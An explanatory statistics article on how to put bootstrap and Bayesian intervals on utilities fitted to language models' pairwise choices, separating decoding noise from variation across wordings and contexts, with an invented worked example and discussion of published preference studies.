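# Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for utilities fitted to language model choices

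## Fitted utilities and the intervals put on them

A fitted utility is a number that summarises how a language model chooses between one option (a task, an object, an event in the news) and others. The model picks options with higher utilities more often. To estimate utilities, researchers ask the model to choose between two options, repeat this over many pairs, and find the set of numbers that best fits the answers. Psychologists have measured human judgments in a similar way since the 1920s.

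A second run of the same study would give somewhat different estimates. The model's answers vary between attempts and with the phrasing of the question, and researchers try only some of the possible phrasings. An interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this variation, but it is easy to compute one that is far too narrow.

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to choose between two options, X and Y. The researcher phrases the question in ten ways (*wordings*) and samples ten answers (*completions*) to each. Within each wording, X and Y are listed first equally often. The model picks X in 80 of the 100 completions, but how often it picks X varies a good deal from wording to wording. The researcher wants to estimate how much higher the utility of X is than that of Y, and how uncertain that estimate is.

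### Collecting the choices

Several later studies build on a procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt shows two of these as Option A and Option B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to reply with only the letter. This forced-choice format does not allow the model to report a tie or answer "it depends".

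One reply carries little information, because a language model samples its words at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so repeating the question would add no information. Mazeika and colleagues left the temperature at the default of 1.0 and collected ten completions per prompt, then swapped the two options and collected ten more. The rest of the analysis uses the share of those 20 completions that favour an option.

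Swapping the order of the options matters because models tend to favor one letter. In one example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, and answers "A" whichever option carries that letter. At $10,000 it takes the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it takes the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret favoring a letter as a way of expressing indifference. As some evidence for this, they find that utilities fitted to the order-averaged data predict held-out choices better. Averaging turns ten out of ten in one order and none out of ten in the other into 50%. A model that always picked the same letter would produce exactly ten out of 20 on every repetition, while 20 coin tosses could easily come up seven or thirteen.

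The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, and in the NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering* the researchers queried 8,965 of them, chosen in rounds that favoured close calls. At 20 completions a pair, that is about 179,000 answers per model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) put all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to the model ten times each. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, also covered every pair, for four sets of 50 items. They put each pair to the model in both orders and under four wordings. A study with only one wording can't measure how much the wording mattered. Of these designs, theirs is the closest to the invented case.

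### Two models of choice

Getting from shares to utilities takes a model of how choices come about. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats an option's utility as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. On each occasion the chooser behaves as if it drew one value for X and one for Y and then picked the higher. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(X) − μ(Y) and variance σ²(X) + σ²(Y). The probability of choosing X is the probability that this difference is above zero:

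P(X over Y) = Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and μ is the fitted utility. The spread σ, called the *choice noise*, describes the choices themselves.

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a utility u and passes the difference through a logistic curve:

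P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(X) − u(Y))))

The odds of choosing X are the exponential of the utility difference. The model has no separate σ for each option. It is a form of logistic regression, so standard statistical software can fit it.

Both formulas can be inverted to get the utility difference in the invented case. Under Bradley-Terry, 80 choices against 20 are odds of 4 to 1, so the difference is ln 4 = 1.39. Under the Thurstonian model with both sigmas at 1, Φ reaches 0.80 at z = 0.84, and multiplying by √2, the denominator in the formula, gives a difference of 1.19. The two numbers describe the same 80% but differ because the logistic distribution is wider than the difference between two normal distributions with sigma 1, so Bradley-Terry utilities come in smaller units. Readers can convert a reported utility gap of 1.3 into a choice rate only if they know the model and its sigmas.

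Both models also make strong assumptions. A Bradley-Terry fit to 500 options has only 499 free parameters to fit 124,750 choice probabilities. Chawla and colleagues tested one consequence of these assumptions. If every option carries the same kind of noise, and X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Seven open-weight language models broke this rule by more than sampling noise can explain, in nearly all combinations of language model and dataset.

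That result is strong evidence against Bradley-Terry as a literal description of the choices. It is weaker evidence against the Thurstonian model of *Utility Engineering*, which Chawla and colleagues name as a target, because that model lets each option have its own σ. Suppose X, Y and Z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and sigmas of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. X then beats Y almost always but beats Z only 58% of the time, which breaks the rule without any incoherence. However, no values of μ and σ can produce a cycle, in which X is favoured over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Chawla and colleagues show such a cycle in the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, while Mazeika and colleagues put the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models they tested. An interval on a fitted utility assumes that the choice model is correct, so it leaves out any error that comes from the model being wrong.

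### What the choices pin down

Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change the result of either formula, because both depend only on differences between utilities. The researcher therefore has to choose where zero lies, since the choice data can't determine it. Fang and colleagues give the two common conventions, which are to make the utilities sum to zero or to set the utility of one reference option to zero.

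The choice of zero point changes the intervals. If Y is the reference, Y has a utility of 0 with no uncertainty, and X has a utility of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25 (calculated below). If the utilities must sum to zero instead, X has 0.69 and Y has −0.69, each with a standard error of 0.125. X's standard error is halved even though we have no more information about X. The difference between X and Y is 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25 either way, which is a good reason to put intervals on differences.

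Choices determine the difference between two options' utilities only if a chain of comparisons connects the options. If a study compares foods with foods and jobs with jobs but never a food with a job, the researcher could add 100 to every food's utility and fit the data equally well.

The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary. Multiplying every μ and every σ in the Thurstonian formula by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. A difference of 1.19 with sigmas of 1 predicts 80%, and so does a difference of 11.9 with sigmas of 10. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) makes the same point about a general noise parameter and uses the usual remedy, which is to fix the noise at some value, often 1, instead of estimating it along with the utilities. In Bradley-Terry, the logistic curve already fixes the scale. When each option has its own σ, the *relative* sizes of the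 sigmas can be estimated from the data, given enough pairs, but the overall scale still needs a convention. Mazeika and colleagues fit 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes, and conventions take up two degrees of freedom, one for the zero point and one for the scale. Without both conventions, two fits to the same data can give different values for every utility and still make the same prediction for every choice.

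### Choice noise and standard error

A table that prints μ = 1.2 and σ = 1.0 side by side invites the reader to take σ for an error bar. It isn't one. Choice noise is how much the choices vary. The standard error is how much the *estimate* would vary if someone repeated the study. For n independent completions of which a share p favour X, the standard error of the Bradley-Terry difference is approximately

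1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Suppose a model picks X in 5,000 of 10,000 completions. Its choices are as noisy as possible, but the estimated utility difference is 0 with a standard error of 0.02, so the researcher knows to within a few hundredths that the model is indifferent.

Now suppose another model has only ten completions and picks X in nine of them. The estimated utility difference is 2.20 with a standard error of 1.05, so the 95% interval is wide even though the model appears to have a clear preference. It runs from 0.13 to 4.26, which corresponds to choosing X between 53% and 99% of the time. If the model picked X all ten times, the estimated difference would be infinite and the formula would give no usable interval. More completions would shrink the standard error for both models, but they would not make the first model less indifferent.

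A baseline in *Utility Engineering* combines choice noise with estimation error. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a chooser that outputs "A" or "B" with 50% probability each, and measured its "average confidence", the share of completions that go to the favoured option, averaged over pairs. The true figure is 50%, but they measured 58.7%. This matches what 20 completions should produce, since 20 tosses of a fair coin put 58.8% on the majority side on average. The even split is choice noise, and the extra 8.7 points come from estimating each share from so few completions.

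Mazeika and colleagues report that fitted utilities predict 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, and in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) all 28 fits pass an accuracy threshold of 85%. This measure of fit depends only on whether the chosen option in each pair has the higher utility. Differences of 0.5 and 4 predict the same choice, so accuracy can be high even when the distances between utilities are estimated very roughly.

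### The simplest interval

A 95% *confidence interval* is computed by a method that should produce a range containing the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the study. The 95% is a property of the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. *Coverage* is the percentage of intervals produced by the method that actually contain the true value. If the method's assumptions fail, its nominal 95% intervals can have a coverage of 60%, and a reader can't detect this from the interval alone.

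A *credible interval* comes from Bayesian analysis. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over the possible values (the prior), updates it with the data to get the posterior, and reports a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Chawla and colleagues report credible intervals for the number of distinct preference orderings behind a set of choices, not for single utilities. For human judgments of moral dilemmas, they estimate 2.57 orderings, with an interval from 2.48 to 2.67.

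The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval without a formula. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the utilities to the new dataset, repeat both steps perhaps a thousand times, and measure how much the estimates vary. Mazeika and colleagues state that most of their major results have bootstrap intervals. They do not state whether they resampled completions, pairs or something else, which makes the intervals hard to interpret.

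If we first treat the 100 completions in the invented case as independent, the standard error is 1 / √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.39 runs from 0.90 to 1.88, which corresponds to choosing X between 71% and 87% of the time. The Thurstonian version uses different units, so its standard error is 0.20 and its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.59, but the two percentages are the same.

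The other two methods give nearly the same interval, so the choice among the three matters little. If the researcher redraws single completions, the middle 95% of bootstrap samples contain from 72 to about 88 choices of X, which gives an interval from 0.94 to about 1.99. This interval extends further above the estimate than below it because, on the logistic scale, the same change in probability is a larger change in utility as choices approach certainty. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior on the probability of choosing X gives a credible interval of 71% to 87% for that probability.

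Both intervals treat the 100 completions as independent, like tosses of one coin. Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses of these models also commonly treat outcomes as independent once the set of comparisons is given. But the completions came from ten wordings, with ten completions for each. If completions under one wording resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, the 100 completions give less information than 100 independent answers would, at least about how the model chooses across wordings in general.

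*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports the size of such effects in a related setting. It uses Bradley-Terry to rank language models by their research proposals, with six comparisons sharing each set of background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11 to 27% wider and did not change the ranking. There is less reason to expect such a mild increase in the invented case, because a change of wording there sometimes switches the model's choice from X to Y.

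## Separating decoding noise from variation across wordings and contexts

In the invented case, the model picks X in 75 of 80 completions under eight of the wordings, but in only 5 of 20 under the other two. Whether this difference should widen the interval depends on the *target*, the quantity the interval is supposed to cover.

### Choosing the target

The narrowest target is the utility difference under one exact prompt. Suppose a company has built a product around the fifth wording and doesn't intend to change it, so the other nine wordings are irrelevant. The model picked X three times out of ten under the fifth wording, so the estimated difference is ln(3/7) = −0.85, which favors Y. If the company repeated its test, only the sampled answers would vary. This variation between completions of the same prompt is *decoding noise*.

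A researcher might instead want the average over a fixed set of wordings, such as ten wordings with equal weight. A repeat of the study would use the same ten, so decoding noise is still the only source of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar case for benchmarks. If the questions on a driving test are public and a learner only has to know the answers to those questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. For most benchmarks, the choice of questions does add uncertainty, because people care about the ability the questions are meant to measure.

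Likewise, someone who writes that a model prefers X to Y usually means the claim to cover untested wordings. The target is an average over a population of wordings, and the ten tested wordings are a sample from it. A repeat of the experiment would use ten new wordings, and perhaps none or perhaps four of them would favour Y. The interval has to allow for this variation as well as for decoding noise. A still broader target also averages over *contexts*, meaning everything else in the model's input, such as the system prompt, persona, language or answer format.

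Researchers who choose a population of wordings have to say which wordings it includes. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) produced 50 wordings by asking a language model to paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" ten at a time, while showing it the earlier ones to avoid duplicates. One of the 50 wordings was about which name the model "would put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first in the alphabet. It is hard to call that a preference between names, so leaving the wording out would be reasonable. Researchers can't identify such wordings by checking whether the answers are consistent. In an earlier version of the experiment, a single ranking accounted for all but 0.2% of the choices between numbers under this wording, while a third of the choices contradicted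 the best ranking when the question was which number the model would "personally fancy".

The result also depends on whether we average choice shares or utility differences. Suppose a model picks X 95% of the time under one wording and 65% under another. The average share is 80%, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 1.39. But the differences under the two wordings are 2.94 and 0.62, which average 1.78. The results differ because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. Fitting one set of utilities to pooled choices gives 1.39, and the calculations below use this method. Averaging the differences is a problem in the invented case, because four wordings have ten choices out of ten, which makes their estimates infinite.

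### Splitting the variance

Let p_w be the probability that the model picks X under wording w, and count a choice of X as 1 and a choice of Y as 0. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single choice, made under a randomly drawn wording, into two parts:

Var(choice) = Var(p_w) + E[p_w(1 − p_w)] = s_w² + s_d²

Here s_w² measures how much the probabilities differ between wordings, and s_d² is the average decoding variance within a wording. Statisticians call these *variance components*.

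Now take the average of K completions under one wording. All K share the same p_w, so averaging divides s_d² by K and leaves s_w² as it was. Averaging over P independently drawn wordings then divides everything by P:

Var(average) = s_w²/P + s_d²/(PK)

Wang applies the same split to benchmark scores, with test questions in the place of wordings.

In the invented case, the estimate of s_d² is the average of p(1 − p) × 10/9 over the ten wordings. The factor of 10/9 is needed because p(1 − p) computed from ten completions slightly understates the variance. The fifth wording gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 10/9 = 0.233, the four unanimous wordings give zero, and the average over all ten is 0.089. The variance of the ten shares around their mean of 0.80 also happens to be 0.089.

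That second figure overestimates s_w². Even ten wordings with identical probabilities would produce somewhat different shares by chance, which adds a tenth of the decoding variance to the variance of the shares. Subtracting that tenth gives 0.089 − 0.009 = 0.080. Wang makes the same correction and finds that without it, the estimate of one variance component was off by about 70% with five answers to each question from MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Using more questions did not reduce the error.

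For the population of wordings, the formula now gives a variance of 0.080/10 + 0.089/100 = 0.0089, so the standard error of the share is 0.094. For the ten stated wordings, only the second term applies, and the standard error is 0.030. Dividing either standard error by 0.8 × 0.2 converts it to Bradley-Terry units.

| Target | Share choosing X | Utility difference | Standard error of the difference |
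|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth wording only | 30% | −0.85 | 0.69 |
| These ten wordings, equally weighted | 80% | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| Population of wordings, same context | 80% | 1.39 | 0.59 |

Treating all 100 completions as independent gave a standard error of 0.25, which is wrong for all of these targets. It is too large for the ten stated wordings, because every repeat would include the same two awkward ones. It is less than half the correct size for the population of wordings.

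Collecting more completions would barely improve the estimate for the population of wordings. Even with unlimited completions under each of the ten wordings, the standard error of the share would fall only from 0.094 to 0.089. In the invented case, wording accounts for 90% of the variance in the average of the 100 completions, but only 47% of the variance in a single choice. Decoding accounts for the other 53%, so it would look like the slightly bigger problem in a study that reports only shares of single-choice variance.

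The estimate of 0.080 is shaky because it depends on the fifth and eighth wordings. Without them, the same calculation gives a wording component slightly below zero. Analysts normally report such an estimate as zero, so a researcher who had sampled only the other eight wordings would have concluded that wording doesn't matter.

With only one completion per wording, decoding noise can't be separated from wording variation. The variance between answers would then estimate s_w² + s_d², which is 0.169 here, and attributing all of it to wording would overstate the wording component by a factor of two. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Brittlebench*, where they altered benchmark questions with typos, padding and paraphrases. They attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to these changes, but treat that figure as an upper bound because they ran each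 version only once.

Contexts add a third term. With C contexts, P new wordings in each and K completions per wording, the variance is

s_c²/C + s_w²/(CP) + s_d²/(CPK)

The invented study has only one context, so C is 1, s_c² enters the variance in full, and the researcher cannot estimate it from the data. If choice shares varied between contexts with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the standard error for the population of contexts would be about 0.17 instead of 0.094. The researcher can either collect more contexts or limit the claim to this one.

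A Thurstonian fit to the pooled choices doesn't separate decoding noise from variation across wordings and contexts. Its choice noise would be the same whether the model picked X 80% of the time under each of ten wordings, or always under eight of them and never under the other two.

### Temperature 0 and token probabilities

Setting the temperature to 0 in principle removes decoding noise, because the model then repeats its answer every time, but it can increase the variation between wordings. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model always picks the option it favoured before under each wording, which gives X under eight wordings and Y under two. The average is still 80%, but every share is now 0 or 1, so the variance between shares doubles from 0.089 to 0.178. The standard error for the population of wordings rises from 0.094 to 0.133. For a given average share p, the decoding and wording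 components always add up to p(1 − p), so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Wang found the same shift in data from CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting what short programs do. Decoding noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Repeating the prompts at temperature 0 would not reveal the problem, because every repeat would agree. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with deterministic settings, so its answer to each question was the same in all ten repeats. Yet when they asked it how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer from the reference prompt. They warn that the settings caused the lack of variation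 across repeats and that the model's true decoding noise is higher.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice either. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reran reasoning tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied between runs about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Many of the systems tested chain several model calls, so a tiny early difference can grow. A one-letter answer leaves less room for that, but researchers who rely on determinism should still send some prompts twice to check that the answers match.

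Temperature also changes the target. For a one-letter answer to a fixed prompt, the log-odds of the two letters are inversely proportional to the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and turns an 80% preference into 94%. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures. This is compatible with the utilities changing in scale, because rescaling does not affect a correlation. The sizes of the utilities still depend on the temperature.

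Token probabilities are a better way to remove decoding noise. Some interfaces report how likely the model is to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives 0.72 to the letter for X and 0.18 to the letter for Y, it would choose X in 0.72/0.90 = 80% of valid answers. One reading of these probabilities for each order of the options replaces any number of completions, and the term s_d²/(PK) drops out of the formula. This removes all sampling uncertainty for the ten stated wordings, but the standard error for the population of wordings falls only to 0.089, as it would with unlimited completions.

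The shortcut fails when the model reasons before it answers. The sampled chain of reasoning often settles the choice before the model outputs the answer letter, so the letter's token probability applies only to that chain. The researcher then has to sample several chains, which reintroduces decoding noise.

### How large the components are in practice

Blumer and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of wording alone. They compared 200 pairs of numbers, 200 pairs of baby names and 200 pairs of fictional cities, in both orders and under all 50 wordings, at temperature 1, for a total of 20,000 choices per model and type of item. They then fitted a statistical model with crossed random effects (every pair appears under every wording), which estimates one variance component for wordings and one for pairs.

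Across 14 combinations of model and item type, wording accounted for 1.3% to 19.5% of the variance and pairs accounted for 3.2% to 42.2%. The remainder was more than half in every combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the largest wording share, on numbers, and the largest pair share, on names. A separate test found that wordings differed by more than sampling noise in 12 of the 14 combinations. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash on numbers (p = 0.62) and on names (p = 0.08). The same model had the lowest wording share of all on cities, yet its wordings differed significantly there, so a non-significant result in this test is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

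Percentages like these are small partly because they describe single choices. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on numbers, the wording component is 0.010 and the remainder is 0.036. If the remainder were all decoding noise, averaging ten completions under one wording would cut it to 0.0036. The wording component would still be 0.010, nearly three times as large.

However, the remainder is probably not all decoding noise. Blumer and colleagues collected one answer for each combination of wording, pair and order, so a wording that reliably reverses one pair adds to the remainder instead of the wording component. The invented case has only one pair, so such a reversal counts fully as wording variation. Its 47% therefore can't be compared directly with their 1 to 20%.

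Nguyen and Ahmad used 30 system prompts that combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". To measure decoding noise, they repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over seeds to the standard deviation over prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the twelve models' mean answers. A ratio above 1 means that noise and prompt effects together exceed the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 valid combinations. Across all 117, the median was 0.87 and the maximum was 5.56.

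Adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise, as the paper acknowledges. Independent sources combine by adding variances, so standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.5, not 0.7. The overstatement can't exceed a factor of √2, so the 14 combinations with a ratio above 2 would stay above 1 if variances were added instead, while some of the other 35 might not. The sum also counts some noise twice if GPT-4o answered the 30 prompts at its default temperature, as the description of the models suggests, because single sampled answers vary with both the prompt and random decoding.

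Changing the task around a question can have a larger effect than rephrasing it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave them no task, and had them make the same pairwise choices. One experiment asked which of two countries has, for example, the better "vibes" or the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, they compared every pair of contexts on six such traits, and the country choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the prompt produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold. They ran these controls on only one of their five models, the open-weight one that reacted most to context, so the contrast may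 be smaller in other models.

Each of the five models also ranked countries of the Global South higher, relative to its own average, when writing a video script and lower when it had no task. Most preference studies ask a bare question with no task, and these results give no reason to treat that condition as a neutral midpoint. They also make it harder to justify treating five hand-picked contexts as a random sample from a population. Reporting a separate utility for each context, or an average over the five named ones, avoids that assumption.

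Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, went furthest by changing the whole method of asking. Eight models responded to 15 outcomes that bear on the welfare of AI systems, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five "instruments": a forced choice, a prediction of the model's own forthcoming choice, a direct question about exchange rates, and two tasks in which the model collects points until a rising penalty makes it stop. Five repeats of everything, plus some open-ended interviews, produced 11,528 responses.

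The main result is that 87.6% of the model-specific signal changed with the instrument, while 12.4% stayed the same. This signal covers only how each model departs from the ranking of outcomes that the models have in common. In simulated data without any instrument effect, the instrument-dependent share was 28% on average and rarely more than 36.5%, so the observed share is far above what the method produces by itself.

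The 87.6% figure rests on only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many answers that Hung could not score. The instruments also differ in much more than wording, and they may not all measure the same thing. Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically (r = 0.99), while forced choice and the two points tasks were close to unrelated (r = 0.01 and −0.29). Hung could not fully rule out that a reversed scale caused the negative correlation. Each instrument had one wording and one context, so the 87.6% does not estimate s_w² or s_c² for forced-choice utilities.

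The instrument effect accounts for 18.6% of all variance in single scores, compared with 31.1% for variation between repeats. Hung also calculated a reliability coefficient, the proportion of variance in a model's measured profile that a new set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. The coefficient is 0.05 for one instrument with one repeat. Ten repeats on one instrument raise it to 0.11, and by the same formula no number of repeats on one instrument can raise it above 0.12. With ten instruments and one repeat each, it is 0.35.

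### Why high correlations don't settle the matter

In apparent contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found consistently high correlations between utilities fitted under different wordings and contexts. They refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after translating the questions into six other languages, after adding typos and odd spacing, after rephrasing the question, and after replacing the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long excerpts from software engineering tasks. Random utilities, which they used for comparison, are a weak baseline, but the agreement far exceeds it.

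Trhlik and colleagues fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes in each of five contexts. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

A correlation compares the shifts with the spread of the options' utilities, which is very large in these lists because the options range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. No rewording will make a model prefer nuclear war to the cure. Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 2 across options, and each wording shifts each option's utility independently with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected correlation between two wordings is then 2²/(2² + 0.4²) = 0.96. If two options' average utilities differ by 0.5, a wording shifts that difference with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2 = 0.57, so it reverses their order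 about 19% of the time. If they differ by 4, a reversal would practically never happen.

In the data, too, the instability appears among closely matched options. The outcomes about human lives differ mainly in the region where a life is saved or extended, and Qwen3-30B's rankings of them in its two least similar contexts correlated at only 0.42.

In the study of 500 outcomes, each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs with 20 completions per pair, so its utility is estimated from about 700 answers. Averaging over that many answers removes most of the decoding noise, but it also dilutes any effect of wording that is specific to one pair. A researcher studying only that pair would see the full effect.

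Finally, correlations ignore scale here, as they do with temperature. If one wording doubled every difference in utility, making the model's choices more decisive, the correlation would still be 1. Ratios between utilities can also change, and Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates differed between contexts by a median factor of 2.47.

The checks by Mazeika and colleagues therefore support a claim about the broad ranking of very different outcomes under superficial changes to the prompt, but not across all contexts. When they told a model to answer as a particular politician, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. A persona is supposed to change the answers, so the low correlation doesn't indicate instability. But the average utility over contexts that included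 all three personas would describe none of them.

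## Choosing what to resample: completions, pairs, options or wordings

A bootstrap imitates a repeat of the study, so the analyst has to decide what a repeat would change. The *resampling unit* is whatever the analyst draws with replacement. The interval includes the variation from redrawing it, but no uncertainty about anything held fixed. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives the usual rule, which is to resample the way the researcher collected the data. A repeat means running the model again if the interval is for the ten stated wordings, or writing ten new wordings if it is for the population of wordings.

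### Completions

The smallest unit to resample is a single completion. In the invented case, the analyst draws ten completions with replacement from the ten under the first wording, does the same for the other nine wordings, and computes the share of X among the resulting 100. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a standard error of 0.028 for the share. Every bootstrap sample contains ten completions from each of the same ten wordings, so the resulting interval applies only to the share of X under those wordings.

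The formula for that target gave 0.030, because it includes the factor of 10/9 that the bootstrap lacks. In general, a bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, where n is the size of the group the analyst draws from (ten here), not of the whole dataset. Hesterberg's example is a British government survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, for which a bootstrap within strata gives standard errors about 29% too small. With one observation per group, as in the data of Blumer and colleagues, the bootstrap standard error is zero.

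Unanimous groups cause a related problem. Resampling ten choices of X always gives ten choices of X, so four of the ten wordings contribute nothing to the standard error. Yet a wording under which the model picks X 90% of the time would produce ten out of ten in 35% of studies. These errors average out over many wordings, but an interval for one unanimous wording would have zero width.

A simpler version ignores the wordings and resamples from all 100 completions at once. Its standard error is 0.040, which is not the right value for any of the targets. One bootstrap sample might contain 15 completions from the fifth wording and another only four, although the researcher fixed the number at ten.

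Resampling responses is an easy default even when a study varies its wordings. In a comparison of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered under five prompt templates, and the intervals came from resampling the responses. For some tasks, the interval from free-text answers did not overlap with the interval from structured answers. Either interval could be accurate for its own format and still be a poor guide to the model's choices in general.

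### Keeping the two orders apart

Completions also differ in which option came first, and a repeat of the study would keep the two orders balanced. The analyst should therefore treat order as a *stratum* and resample the completions with X first separately from those with Y first.

If X is listed first in ten of 20 prompts and second in the other ten, a model that always answers "A" chooses X exactly ten times in every repeat. A bootstrap that mixes the two orders treats the 20 choices like coin tosses and gives a standard error of √(0.25/20) = 0.11. In Bradley-Terry units, the interval runs from −0.88 to 0.88. Resampling ten completions from each order separately gives the correct standard error of zero.

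Stratifying also makes the groups smaller. The invented study has five completions per wording and order, so the correction for small groups rises from √(10/9) to √(5/4).

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the 50% in such a case as indifference. They base this on the improved fit to held-out choices and on the pairs where neither option wins clearly in both orders. In a small random sample of these pairs, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", and each model tended to favour the same letter across all such pairs. The models seem to choose by letter when they have no strong preference between the options.

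However, a bias towards one letter would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model prefers X by 0.5 in Bradley-Terry units, and labelling an option "A" adds 5 to its score. The model then answers "A" about 99% of the time in either order, and X's average share is 50.3%. Without the bias it would be 62%. Its effect also disappears when one option is much better, as in the example with $10,000 and a car. So the evidence supports averaging over orders to predict choices, but it doesn't show that an average of 50% always means indifference. A stratified bootstrap gives the right interval for the order-averaged share, but it can't reveal a preference that the letter bias has hidden.

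### Whole wordings

To generalize to the population of wordings, the analyst draws ten wordings with replacement from the ten in the study and keeps all ten completions of each, in both orders. A bootstrap sample might contain the first wording three times and the fifth not at all. The standard error of the share of X is now 0.089, or 0.094 after multiplying by √(10/9). Dividing these standard errors by 0.8 × 0.2 converts them to the utility scale, as before.

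| What the analyst redraws | Standard error of the share | Utility difference, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completions within each wording | 0.028 | 1.39 ± 0.35 |
| All 100 completions together | 0.040 | 1.39 ± 0.49 |
| Whole wordings | 0.089 | 1.39 ± 1.10 |
| Whole wordings, with the small-sample correction | 0.094 | 1.39 ± 1.15 |

The last interval runs from 0.23 to 2.54, which corresponds to choosing X between 56% and 93% of the time. With all 100 completions together, the range was 71% to 87%. Both intervals exclude zero, but the narrower one suggests a firm preference, while the wider one allows for a very weak preference.

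Even ±1.15 is probably too narrow, because ten wordings are few for a bootstrap. The multiplier of 1.96 is meant for a known standard error, and ten wordings give only a rough estimate of it. For ten observations from a bell curve, Hesterberg calculates that a simple bootstrap interval misses the true value 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true value about 90% of the time. The traditional remedy is to use the t distribution's multiplier, which is 2.26 for ten observations. This widens the interval to 1.39 ± 1.33 and puts its lower end at 0.05, barely above indifference.

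The shares in the invented case are also skewed. Eight lie between 80% and 100%, and the other two are 20% and 30%. The middle 95% of bootstrap samples run from a share of about 60% to about 95%, or from 0.41 to 2.94 in utility, so this *percentile interval* sits higher than the symmetric one. Hesterberg favours percentile intervals for skewed data and t intervals for small samples. This sample is both skewed and small, so reporting both intervals is more honest than choosing one.

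No adjustment can supply wordings that the researcher never tried. If a fifth of all possible wordings favour Y, 11% of studies with ten random wordings will include none of them. In those studies, the bootstrap resamples ten wordings that agree, so it gives a small standard error. Increasing the number of bootstrap samples from 1,000 to 10,000, as Hesterberg advises when accuracy matters, reduces the random error from resampling but adds no information about wordings.

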